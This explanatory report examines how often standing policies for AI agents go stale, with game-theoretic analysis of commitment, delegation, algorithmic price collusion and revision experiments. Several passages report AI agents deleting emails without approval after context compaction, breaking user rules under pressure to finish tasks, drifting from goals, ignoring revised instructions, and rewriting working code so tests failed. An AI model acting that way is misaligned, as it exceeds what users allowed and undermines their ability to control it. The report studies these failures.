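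Inattention, by contrast, shortens the best interval, at least at first. If, in half of all reviews, the user taps "keep as it is" without looking, the best interval falls to between 11 and 12 days, because the household needs extra reviews to make up for the wasted ones. This assumes that more frequent reviews don't make people less attentive, but they seemed to in the tester study. If they do, the extra reviews might achieve nothing.

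### How programmers maintain their agents' instructions

The best evidence on how policies age comes from instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. These sit in a software project's folder, and a coding agent reads them at the start of each session. They contain rules, such as a ban on a certain library, and descriptions, such as where the tests are. Strictly speaking, only the rules are standing policies, but agents act on both.

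Some programmers often edit the instruction files for their coding agents. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 2,303 of these files in *Agent READMEs* and found that 59% to 67%, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes to a project). The median gap between edits was about a day for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and about three days for GitHub Copilot. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions and only 19 removed any, so the files tend to grow.

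Many other files never change. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found only one recorded edit for 40.4% of the 448 files whose history they examined. They may have missed some edits, because their records covered only changes that went through a formal proposal. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) puts the share at 58% of 6,145 configuration files, about two-thirds of them less than six months old. The share may be higher still in company projects. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed.

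The median gap between edits can be one day even though many files are neglected, because it covers only edits that took place. A file with thirty edits in its first month counts heavily, and a file that nobody touched again doesn't count at all. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) instead measures the time since the last edit. Across 367 files the median was 48 days, and a quarter of the files had gone 167 days or more without an edit. Programmers seem to revise their instructions in a burst and then stop.

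Users may stop revising an instruction file because it is still right. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) comes closest to measuring how quickly these files go out of date. The study followed 44,732 statements in instruction files that named a real file or folder, and checked when the path disappeared. Of these statements, 2.6% went out of date, a rate of 0.99 per 100 statements per month. At that rate, a file with nine such statements, the median number, would have one go out of date about every eleven months.

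Half of the statements that went out of date did so within about 20 days of being written. Ghimire and Damian conclude that drift comes early, perhaps because programmers write the file while they are still reorganising the project. But they followed the typical statement for only 1.7 months, so they had little chance of observing late drift. If the early pattern is real, the model's assumption of constant variance is wrong, and a new policy should get its first review after a week or two.

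Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, flagged references as pointing to missing code in 23% of 356 repositories. That figure is high partly because it counts every repository with at least one flagged reference, and only 32 of the 50 flagged references that one author checked by hand were out of date.

Some policies don't fit even when they are new. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and existing code already broke 33 of them when somebody wrote them down. Many described the program the team wanted to have. A household might similarly set a cap of €200 because that is what it would like to spend, and the agent would leave things out of even the first order. The model starts the gap at zero, which is wrong for such policies.

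### What an outdated instruction costs

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested three outdated instructions from real projects. In 732 runs, two models tried to fix bugs with each instruction left alone, corrected or deleted. The agents followed an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs. With that command, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took about two more steps per run than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. The agents never followed an outdated pointer to a piece of code, because the tasks didn't require it. They fixed the bug in nearly every run whether the instruction was outdated, corrected or deleted, so a user who looked only at the results would not have noticed a difference.

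Xu and Wu found larger effects in 40 small projects they built, in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

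The constant k, which turns a gap into a loss, can vary enormously between two rules in the same file. An outdated rule causes no loss until a task calls for it, and the size of the loss then depends on whether the agent can notice the problem and recover. A household's agent will get an error message if it orders from a shop's old web address, but not if it orders nappies in a size the baby has outgrown.

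### Agents that stop following an unchanged policy

Researchers use the term goal drift for an agent's departure from its original objective over a long task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) found goal drift in every model tested. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The models had to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to cut emissions. All except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini that had already drifted, several continued to depart from the goal.

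In a test very close to a policy revision, Menon and colleagues also rewrote the agent's original instructions after 15 steps to favour low emissions over profit, without announcing the change in a message. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently carried on as before. These models are now at least a year old, but the result suggests that a changed setting may not take effect in a conversation full of examples of the old policy. It would be safer to tell the agent about the revision or start a new session.

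Agents can also overlook a limit because the user stated it long ago. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, gave agents a safety rule, such as asking before deleting emails, and returned to the task after a long unrelated conversation. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.0% when the user repeated the rule. They also prove that if the chance of a breach never falls below some fixed level above zero, a breach eventually becomes certain. If each order has a 1% chance of a breach, a household that places a hundred orders has a 63% chance of at least one.

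The loss is often more abrupt when the agent compresses its history into a summary. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Before the compression, the agent deleted nothing in all 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints. When a separate program extracted the constraints and added them back, more than 90% survived.

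Stored memories also complicate revision. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), once earlier facts had reversed, memory systems that only add entries did worse than no memory, while systems that revoked the contradicted entries stayed accurate. An agent that remembers both the €200 cap and the €250 cap may apply either.

Pressure to finish a task also makes breaches more common. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, telling agents to keep going raised the average breach rate from 4.7% to 8.5% for rules the user stated directly, and from 32.2% to 43.6% for the same rules in a document. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) reports a rise from 38.9% to 68.8% for three open models on tasks they could not complete within the rules. Both experiments forced agents to choose between the rule and the task, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

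The version of the model with sudden events fits most of this better than a random walk does. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable AI models made money in most runs of a simulated vending-machine business, but every model had some runs that suddenly went wrong and rarely recovered. Reviews are a poor remedy for such failures because the constraint can disappear in the middle of an afternoon, and no sensible review interval is that short. Software that restates the policy before each relevant action, or blocks actions that break it, deals with the problem directly.

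### Reviews after an event, and permissions that expire

When reviews follow a calendar, the user pays for each one before knowing whether the policy needs to change. If the agent can track the mismatch at no cost, the user can wait until it is large enough to be worth correcting. For the random walk above, the best rule is to review when the mismatch costs about €0.69 a day. Reviews then happen every 35 days on average, and the total cost falls from €0.40 to €0.23 a day. Tracking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than €0.17 a day, including the cost of any false alarms.

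An agent can catch some outdated guidance if it is told to look for it. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code where it conflicted with the documentation and to report each conflict. Both agents then reported conflicts in all 160 runs, and the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Agents don't reliably do this unprompted. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, no agent repaired the outdated file.

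Programmers already revise mostly in response to events. Shanto and colleagues found that 65.2% of edits to CLAUDE.md files accompanied a code change, and that 48.2% of edits to Copilot's files came in the two weeks after an agent's work failed or was heavily criticised. Ghimire and Damian found that programmers had corrected 61% of the outdated statements, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. When people miss an event that should prompt a revision, they seem to leave the outdated policy in place, so a scheduled review is still a useful backstop.

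Errors are another useful trigger for a review. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found in two sets of records that an agent's mistakes were easier to predict when its recent ones were known. The analysis is exploratory, and one of the tests included only 52 incidents. But if mistakes cluster, it makes sense to check the next few orders closely after a bad one, and to check less after a month without trouble. A change of model should also prompt a review, since the user can't see its effects on the settings page.

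Under both kinds of review, a policy continues if the user does nothing, whereas under expiry the agent loses the permission. Expiry suits permissions that pile up, because it removes the forgotten ones, but it doesn't suit limits. If the €200 cap expired, the agent could spend any amount, so the authority to spend up to €200 should expire instead. Even then, the household may find that no groceries are coming, and someone who has to renew ten permissions to get them will probably renew all ten without reading them.

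Android phones use a milder form of expiry and withdraw permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. People lose little, because they weren't using those apps. An agent's permission to order from a shop could likewise lapse after a few months without an order. But this method would never catch the outdated cap, because a policy can go out of date while the agent still uses it every week.

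### The missing numbers

None of these studies measures σ², the speed at which wishes about spending, approvals or approved sellers change, for any user of an agent. Ghimire and Damian measured how quickly file paths go out of date, and Mehtiyev and colleagues measured how many extra steps one outdated command causes. Both numbers concern software, and neither converts easily into euros a day. The cost of a review, the errors that reviews introduce and how quickly attention falls as reviews become more frequent are also unknown. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to measure when programmers make different kinds of change, which would help to separate corrections from changes of mind.

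Companies that run shopping agents could estimate σ² from their own records by dividing the square of each change to a cap by the number of days since the previous review. An estimate based only on unprompted changes would be too high, because people tend to open the settings when the gap is already large. Asking a random sample of users to review their caps at random times would avoid this bias, as long as they read the question.

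## When does limiting revision make cooperation possible?

On the invented figures above, limiting the household to one revision every 30 days would cost it about three cents a day in drift. That excludes anything the household might gain from having a policy it can't change. The supermarket's 5% discount for three months' custom, for example, is worth €10 a week if the household spends €200 a week there. If a three-month lock cost as much as leaving the cap unreviewed for 90 days, it would cost just under €4 a week more than reviewing the cap at the best interval, so the household would still gain just over €6 a week.

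### Instructions that a negotiator cannot change

The classic argument for giving up the freedom to change one's mind comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The seller knows this, so has little reason to believe a vow to pay no more than $16,000. But suppose the buyer is an agent for a company whose directors have authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The inflexibility helps the buyer only because the seller knows about it, and would otherwise be, in Schelling's words, "a needless surrender of flexibility".

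Most current AI agents would struggle to use this tactic. Suppose a household's agent is negotiating for a second-hand cargo bike and may pay at most €900. If the user can raise the limit with a tap, a seller who knows this will hold out for more and tell the agent to ask for a higher limit. If the user can raise the limit only on the first of the month, and the seller is moving house before then, the seller has good reason to accept €900.

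### When both sides bind themselves

The seller's agent may have a fixed limit too. Suppose the bike is worth €1,100 to the household and €800 to the seller, so any price in between would benefit both. If the household has fixed a maximum of €900 and the seller a minimum of €1,000, there will be no sale. Schelling describes the same accident between two people who bargain by letter, where an offer binds its writer once signed. Their letters can cross in the post, leaving both committed to incompatible demands. He notes that a party that cannot receive messages has an advantage, because the other side's announcements cannot deter it.

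The household and the seller have €300 to share. The table assumes that they split it equally if neither has fixed a limit.

| | Seller stays flexible | Seller fixes €1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Household stays flexible | €150 each | Household €100, seller €200 |
| Household fixes €900 | Household €200, seller €100 | Nothing for either |

If only the household can fix its limit, it gains €50 by doing so. If both sides can, and each must decide without knowing what the other has done, then in one equilibrium each fixes its limit a third of the time. (In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.) One sale in nine then falls through, and each side gets €133 on average, less than the €150 it would get if neither could fix a limit. In other equilibria one side always gives way, but the two sides would need a way to settle which. A product that offered everybody unchangeable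 negotiating limits could therefore leave everybody worse off.

Limits are less dangerous when users can change them by accepting some loss. *Commitment Tactics* (2009) points out that many commitments in bargaining are of this kind. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargainers who can hold firm only because they would lose something by conceding. When their demands are incompatible, one of them concedes at a loss after a delay. With a 24-hour activation delay, the bike sale might go through a day late. But the household would also gain less from its limit, because a seller who could wait a day would have less reason to give in.

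So far, the household and the seller have been dividing a gain that already exists. Every euro the household wins by committing to €900 comes from the seller, and Schelling sets aside the search for mutually profitable deals at the outset. A limit on revision can create a gain when it makes a promise believable, as with the promise of three months' custom.

### Contracts that the other side can see

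Economists call it strategic delegation when someone appoints an agent partly to influence what others do. The agents in this literature are usually people, such as managers, and their principals steer them with pay. A contract can give an agent an incentive to keep a promise that the principal would be tempted to break.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, showed that when everyone knows the agents' contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the only equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In their example, two firms choose how much to produce, so the firms may gain at their customers' expense.

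Secrecy removes most of this effect. A firm can claim that it told its manager to cooperate, but its rival knows the firm would do better by secretly telling the manager the opposite. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that secret contracts do not change the equilibrium outcomes under certain conditions. The main ones are that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, that everyone knows this, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that the parties adopted for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk, may also commit the agent credibly. The household's spending cap might work the same way. A seller who cannot see the cap may still believe it exists, because households have budgets whether or not they are bargaining.

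Outsiders may also draw conclusions from the fact that someone has sent an agent. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, illustrate this with a game in which a proposer splits $6 with a responder. The proposer can offer $1 and keep $5, or offer $5 and keep $1. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. If the responder hires an agent, the proposer may reason that nobody would pay for an agent without telling it to refuse low offers. The proposer then offers $5 without seeing the contract. This reasoning is less convincing for AI agents, because people mostly use them to save time, so an agent's presence reveals little about its instructions.

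### What renegotiation does to a promise

Koçkesen and Ok assume that the principal and the agent cannot renegotiate once the game has begun. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, drops that assumption. A firm signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market, for instance by committing to produce so much that entry would be unprofitable. Once the rival has entered, the firm and the workers would both do better to cut production, so they change the contract. The rival foresees this and enters anyway. If the firm or its workers have private information, they find it harder to agree on the cut, so the contract still has some deterrent effect.

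Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied contracts that the parties announce in public and may then renegotiate in secret. They found that the announcement can still matter in some games, according to *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009). Whether it does depends on whether one side pushing harder makes the other push harder or back off, and on whether each side's actions help or hurt the other. Gerratana and Koçkesen study a different obstacle to renegotiation. A party who must consent to a change but cannot see what the opponent has done may refuse a change that would have been worth making. The original contract then still influences the opponent in some games but not others.

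Open renegotiation does much less damage. In the model of *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, the owners of two firms can change their managers' contracts, but only before the managers start to compete and only if the other firm can see the changes. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can reach the highest joint profit.

In all these models, changing a contract requires a second party's consent. A user can revise an AI agent's policy without the agent's consent, so the user's promise is weaker than a firm's contract with its workers unless somebody else prevents the change. A payment service could do this by refusing to raise a cap before an agreed date. Schelling pointed out that the seller of the house could offer such a third party a modest sum to release the buyer. As a solution, he imagined institutions that would enforce commitments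 as their business and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. A company that enforced the same activation delay for millions of users would have a similar reason to refuse exceptions.

A standing policy can support cooperation only if the counterpart sees it and believes that the user will not change it in secret.

### A single exchange between two agents

Two families have agreed, through their agents, to a single swap of outgrown baby things by post. Both parcels leave at noon on Saturday. Each agent can pack good things or worn-out ones, and the table shows how much the swap is worth to each family.

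| | Other family sends good things | Other family sends worn things |
|---|---|---|
| You send good things | 3 each | You 0, they 5 |
| You send worn things | You 5, they 0 | 1 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other family does, a family gets more by sending worn things (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both send worn things and get 1 each.

Now suppose each family publishes a conditional policy: send good things if the other family's published policy does the same, and worn things if not. If both publish it, they get 3 each. A family that published "always send worn things" would get 1, because the other agent would read this and send worn things too. Neither family can gain by switching alone, so the agreement is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both families to publish "always send worn things", because again neither can do better by switching alone.

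The words "does the same" create a logical difficulty, because each policy refers to the other. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (Wärneryd, 2014) proves that players cannot both see each other's strategies completely and be free to use any strategy. Given any supposedly complete list of strategies, one can construct another that is not on it. Wärneryd avoids this problem by letting players see only which class a strategy belongs to. For the families, an independent service could award a badge to any policy under which the agent sends good things to badge holders and worn things to everyone else. An agent would then need to check only for the badge, and the families could keep the rest of their policies private, including how much they would be willing to pay.

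The agreement fails if the families can revise their policies in secret. A family that changes its policy on Saturday morning, after the other agent has checked the badge for the last time, can send worn things and get 5 instead of 3. The other family can work this out and do the same. Both then switch and get 1 each, so the badges don't help them cooperate.

Even imperfect detection can prevent this. If the other agent detects the switch in time with probability q, the family that switches can expect a payoff of 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, which is no better than 3 when q is at least one half.

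Advance notice restores the agreement completely. Suppose every revision becomes public as soon as a family requests it and takes effect 24 hours later, and each agent checks the other's policy at 11 on Saturday. If a family requests a change after noon on Friday, it takes effect too late to change the parcel, so the family's agent sends good things and the family gets 3. If the family requests the change earlier, the other agent sees it and sends worn things, so the family gets 1 rather than 5.

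The notice can be short because it only has to cover the time between the other agent's last check and the point when that agent can no longer undo its action, which here is one hour. For agents that can check each other seconds before a payment, a delay of a few minutes would be enough.

Advance notice works so well here because the policies are conditional. Suppose instead that the second family's policy is to send good things regardless of what the first family does, and that it too must wait 24 hours for a revision. The first family requests its change at 11 am on Friday. The second family sees this at 1 pm and requests a change too, but that change takes effect at 1 pm on Saturday, an hour after the parcels have left, so the second family still sends good things.

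### Repeated dealings and slow responses

When two parties deal with each other every day, a limit on revision can make cooperation harder. The threat of a response deters each side from cheating, and the limit weakens that threat by slowing the response.

Suppose the household's agent and a grocer's agent play the same game daily. As long as both cooperate, each gets 3 a day. If the grocer starts to cheat, it gets 5 a day until the household responds n days later, and from then on both get 1. Let δ be the weight that the grocer gives to tomorrow relative to today. With this weighting, a steady 3 a day has to be worth at least as much as 5 a day for n days and 1 a day afterwards:

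3 ≥ 5(1 − δⁿ) + 1·δⁿ,

which simplifies to

δⁿ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If δ is 0.98, cooperation survives a response lag of 34 days, because 0.98³⁴ is 0.503. With a lag of 60 days, 0.98⁶⁰ is 0.298 and cheating is worth as much to the grocer as a steady 3.8 a day, so cooperation fails.

A δ of 0.98 can be read as a 2% chance each day that the dealings will end, for example because the household moves away. They would then last about 50 days on average. This reading makes more sense than one based only on a preference for money now, which would have to be absurdly strong. The table shows the longest lag that cooperation can survive at other values of δ.

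| Chance per day that dealings end | δ | Average duration in days | Longest response lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 | 6 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 50 | 34 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 100 | 68 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 1,000 | 692 |

With these payoffs, the household must be able to respond within a little under 70% of the expected length of the dealings. Parties who expect to deal with each other for years can therefore tolerate revision that would be too slow for parties who expect to do so for only a few weeks. This limit assumes the harshest possible response, in which the household never cooperates again. A household that stopped ordering for only a week would have to respond sooner.

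The response lag includes the time the household takes to notice the cheating, the wait for the next chance to revise, and any activation delay. If the household can revise its policies only on the first of the month, a grocer who starts to cheat just after that date can continue for up to 31 days before the household can respond. At a δ of 0.98, this lag is just short enough for cooperation to last. Adding an activation delay of a week would bring the lag to 38 days, and cooperation would end.

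Advance notice shortens the lag between a policy change taking effect and the other side's response. If the grocer has to announce a change 30 days before it takes effect, a household that needs 60 days to respond is exposed for only 30. If both sides face the same public notice period, the household is exposed only for as long as it takes to see the announcement. A long revision interval doesn't shorten the lag. When both sides can revise only on the first of the month, the grocer can change its policy on 1 May without warning, and the household has to wait until June. An activation delay with public notice is therefore the better way to support cooperation.

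However, notice covers only changes of policy. If the grocer's staff put bruised fruit in the box, they don't announce it, so the household needs a quick way to respond.

### What a conditional policy leaves for revision

A conditional policy, such as the household's 3% limit on the supermarket's price rises, lets the agent respond without anyone revising the policy. The agent shops weekly, so the response lag is at most a week, even if the user cannot open the settings until June.

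This works only for conduct that the policy covers. The supermarket could keep its prices the same but sell smaller packs, or deliver milk that goes off the next day. The agent would keep ordering, and the household would have to wait for its next chance to revise the policy. Revision rights therefore matter most in situations the user did not foresee when writing the policy. The more completely a policy covers the ways a counterpart might cheat, the longer its user can safely go without being able to revise it.

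Longer conditions make it harder for an agent to judge whether the supermarket has broken them, and the agent may stop ordering over an honest mistake. They are also harder for the supermarket to understand well enough to rely on. A short list of conditions and a right to leave at two weeks' notice might be worth more to both sides than an elaborate policy without that right.

### Random chances to revise before a deadline

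Cooperation can also arise while people are still free to revise, before any action takes effect. *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications* (Kamada and Kandori, 2019) studies revision games, in which two players each prepare an action and get chances to revise at random moments before a deadline. At each chance, both players can change what they have prepared, and both can see everything that has happened so far. The actions they last prepared take effect once, at the deadline.

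In one example, the players produce goods for each other. A gift of size *a* raises the receiver's payoff by *a* and lowers the giver's by *ca*², where *c* is a constant. In a single round without revision, neither player would give anything. In the revision game, both can start by preparing the gift size that maximizes their combined payoff. If chances to revise come once a day on average, they keep that size until one day before the deadline. From then on, the closer the deadline is when a chance comes, the smaller the gift they prepare. If either player departs from this plan, both prepare nothing at every later chance.

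Early on, players follow the plan because if one cuts the gift, the other will probably respond before the deadline. Later a response is less likely, so players can rely on each other only for small gifts. The temptation to withhold a small gift is slight, because halving a gift halves its value to the receiver but cuts the giver's loss to a quarter. On average the players get 74% of what full cooperation would give them.

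That share does not depend on how often the chances to revise come, as long as the preparation lasts longer than the average wait for one. With hourly chances, the gifts would start to shrink an hour before the deadline instead of a day before, and the players would still get 74%. So in this example, frequent revision does not undermine cooperation, because both players see every revision and can respond at the same moments.

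The result depends on players being able to take small steps. Kamada and Kandori show that if the giver loses the same amount from each extra unit, and the benefit per unit is also constant, the players give nothing from the start. The same happens in the baby-clothes swap, where a parcel is either good or worn. Near the deadline both families would choose worn things, so neither gains from restraint just before then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier moment, back to the start.

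Cooperation is possible without small steps if nobody knows when the deadline will come. In another of Kamada and Kandori's examples, two samurai guard a village that bandits will attack once, on an unknown night. Each evening they see whether the other has turned up at the gate. They get 2 each if both defend and 0 each if both hide. If only one defends, he gets −1 and the one who hides gets 3. The game is mathematically the same as a repeated one, even though the fight happens only once. With these payoffs, patient samurai can keep turning up as long as the chance of an attack on any given night is no more than two in three.

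Sellers can cooperate in the same way at their customers' expense. Kamada and Kandori also consider two shops that revise their posted prices before opening. If customers regard the shops as interchangeable, the shops cannot keep prices up at all. But if travelling from one shop to the other costs a customer a fifth of what the product is worth to that customer, the shops can secure 54% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring.

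### Pricing algorithms that rivals can read

Sellers who use software to set prices may be able to make their conduct both visible and hard to change. Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, models firms that commit to a pricing algorithm until they get a chance to revise it. Competitors may discover how the algorithm works. Salcedo concludes that collusion is inevitable within certain parameter ranges, meaning that the firms' long-run joint profits come close to those of a monopolist in every equilibrium.

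A simplified example from *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) shows why limiting revision can make cooperation possible. Two grocers can each charge a high or a low price, and they get random chances to revise their pricing algorithms. At first, the second grocer always charges the low price. When the first gets a chance to revise, it can do no better for now than charge the low price too, but it can do so with an algorithm that matches its rival's price. When the second grocer's chance comes, it sees that the first will match its price, whether low or high. It adopts a matching algorithm as well, and both charge the high price from then on. They have never communicated, so competition law may not apply to them.

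Each grocer needs to know how the other's software responds, and to expect it to keep responding that way for a while. A seller can learn a matching rule without seeing the other's code, by trying out prices and watching what happens. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* reports evidence that large online retailers commit to automated strategies in the short run.

Salcedo's claim that monopoly is inevitable depends on revisions being extremely rare, as Lamba and Zhuk (2026) point out in their *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*. The claim holds when sellers give almost no weight to what happens after the next revision. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that later period gets as little as half the total weight only if a seller's chances to revise are 20 years apart on average, and as little as a tenth only if they are about 180 years apart. With five chances a year, which Lamba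 and Zhuk consider more realistic, the later period gets 99% of the weight, and many outcomes are possible, including competitive prices. They also object that Salcedo lets algorithms respond to each customer's arrival, whereas real ones mostly react to competitors' prices.

Lamba and Zhuk still expect collusion at realistic revision rates. They show that both sellers earn at least the competitive profit, and that at least one eventually earns about as much as under monopoly or more. But the result depends on assuming that a seller looks only at the rival's current algorithm and ignores how the two arrived there. They defend this assumption by arguing that the alternatives require implausibly intricate sequences of moves. Readers who think sellers do respond to each other's history have less reason to accept the conclusion.

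Prices also depend on the sellers' software. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes work by Jason Hartline and two graduate students on "no-swap-regret" algorithms. Such an algorithm learns until it could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one price with another. When two of them compete, any equilibrium they reach has competitive prices, because threats have no effect on them. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos simulated two sellers whose software learned by trial and error. Collusion was weaker when the sellers updated their prices at different times, especially if the software ignored the rival's earlier prices.

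A regulator could not rely on more frequent revisions of the algorithms to protect the household from two such grocers, since Lamba and Zhuk expect high prices even with five revisions a year. Requiring public notice before each revision could make matters worse by helping each grocer see what the other was about to do. Notice protects the two families swapping baby clothes, whose cooperation, unlike the grocers', harms nobody else.

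## What happened to cooperation in experiments that varied revision?

The two families swapping baby clothes can cooperate because each agent reads the other family's policy before the parcels leave. In some economics experiments, people wrote policies for a long game but could not read each other's. In two of these experiments, limits on revision never noticeably raised cooperation, and in some conditions they roughly halved it.

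### Fixed, revisable and consent-only rules

In late 2011, 288 students at Maastricht University took part in an experiment on competition between two firms. Each student played ten games against opponents the computer drew at random from the same group of eight. Games lasted about eight rounds on average, and players did not know which round would be the last. In every round, each player picked one of four actions, ranging from full cooperation to open aggression. The players represented firms, so cooperating meant competing less, which would hurt their imaginary customers.

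Before a game started, each student chose an opening action and wrote a rule for responding to each of the four actions the opponent might have taken in the previous round. One rule was to copy the opponent's last action. The computer then followed the rule, much as an agent applies a conditional policy.

A third of the students had to keep their rule for the whole game. Another third could change it after any round by giving up 1 point, and the rest could change it only if their opponent agreed. All of them could override the rule for a single round by giving up 3 points. In each group, half of the students played a game that resembles price competition, and half played one that resembles quantity competition.

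The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players captured. Full cooperation is 100%, and the equilibrium payoff of a single round is 0%.

| | Price-like game | Quantity-like game |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 10.9% | 17.6% |
| Each player may revise alone | 23.2% | 16.5% |
| Revision needs the opponent's consent | 10.1% | 16.9% |

In the price-like game, students who could revise alone captured more than twice as much of the gain as students with fixed rules. Only six groups of eight played under each combination of game and condition, but chance is unlikely to produce a difference this large. In the quantity-like game, revision made no detectable difference.

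Students who could revise alone in the price-like game changed their rule after only 3% of rounds. But in the last four games, 43.5% of them opened with full cooperation, compared with 19.6% of students with fixed rules and 14.6% of those who needed consent. They also wrote more generous rules, with 52% telling the computer to answer full cooperation with full cooperation, compared with 33% and 30% of the other two groups, respectively. So a right to revise can affect what people are willing to try even if they rarely use it, and a company that counted only how often its users changed their settings would miss this.

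### Why price and quantity gave different results

The selfish reply to cooperation is fairly mild in the price-like game and harsh in the quantity-like game. If two grocers have both set high prices, one who cares only about tomorrow's takings will undercut the other a little, which still leaves the price above its usual competitive level. If two bakeries have both cut their output to keep bread expensive, one that cares only about tomorrow will bake more than it would under ordinary competition, because its rival has left so many customers unserved.

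In the quantity-like game, 22% to 37% of the students' rules answered the selfish reply with the most aggressive action, compared with 2% to 4% in the price-like game. When cooperation broke down, players in the price-like game could still end up cooperating in part, while players in the quantity-like game were more likely to lower each other's payoffs.

This explains why the two games differ, but not why revision helped in one of them. In theory, revision shouldn't matter in either game, because a player who would want to change a rule after some event can write that change into the rule from the start, if the rule can be complicated enough. In practice, people don't plan for everything, and the researchers think players worry about what will happen if their opponent has written a very different rule.

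They call this fear of miscoordination. They define it as the gap between what a player gets if the opponent chooses the same strategy and the worst the player could get with that strategy. Suppose the families agree to eight weekly swaps instead of one, and one family tells its agent to send good things every week. With the payoffs used earlier, that family expects 3 a week, or 24 in all. If the other family sends worn things throughout, the first family gets nothing, 24 less than it expected. But if it can revise its policy after the first bad parcel, it gets 0 in the first week and 1 in each of the other seven, only 17 less than it expected. A conditional policy that answered worn things with worn things would limit the loss just as well, but the family would have to think of it beforehand.

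The researchers calculated that cooperative strategies carry more of this risk in the price-like game, so there is more risk for the right to revise to reduce. This explanation fits the results, but they did not measure players' fears. They also considered a rival theory, which predicts the opposite result, that cooperation falls because players who can revise forgive each other too easily for their threats to deter anyone. The students showed little sign of such forgiveness. After rounds of mutual punishment, those who wanted to change their rules rarely made them more cooperative.

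In the consent condition, requiring agreement was almost the same as forbidding revision. In the last four games, pairs agreed on a change only 9 times in the price-like game and 6 times in the quantity-like game, out of more than 1,200 interactions in each. A standing policy that a user can change only with the counterpart's agreement may likewise be fixed in practice, even if the contract allows amendments.

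### A fee for changing the rules

Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, found a larger effect in a prisoner's dilemma. Students at Purdue University wrote if-then rules of any complexity, and the computer played them. Each game had a 98% chance of continuing after every round, for an expected length of 50 rounds. Everyone had ten minutes to write rules before the first game and one minute to change them before each later game. During a game, some players could unlock and change their rules for free, while the others had to pay 250 points each time, five times the most anyone could earn in a round.

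In the later games, players who could revise their rules for free cooperated in 57.3% of rounds, compared with 27.2% for players who had to pay a fee. Those with free revision unlocked their rules an average of 2.37 times per game, compared with 0.18 times for those who faced the fee. The gap in cooperation was smaller in the first five games, at 35.9% to 23.3%. It grew because players who could revise for free learned to cooperate as they gained experience, while those who faced the fee hardly improved.

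Players' strategies also changed. Romero and Rosokha estimated from players' moves how many were using each of 20 well-known strategies. With free revision, the share playing tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, rose from 14% in the first three games to 36% in games five to seven. With the fee, that share rose from 15% to 17%, and never cooperating was still the most common strategy.

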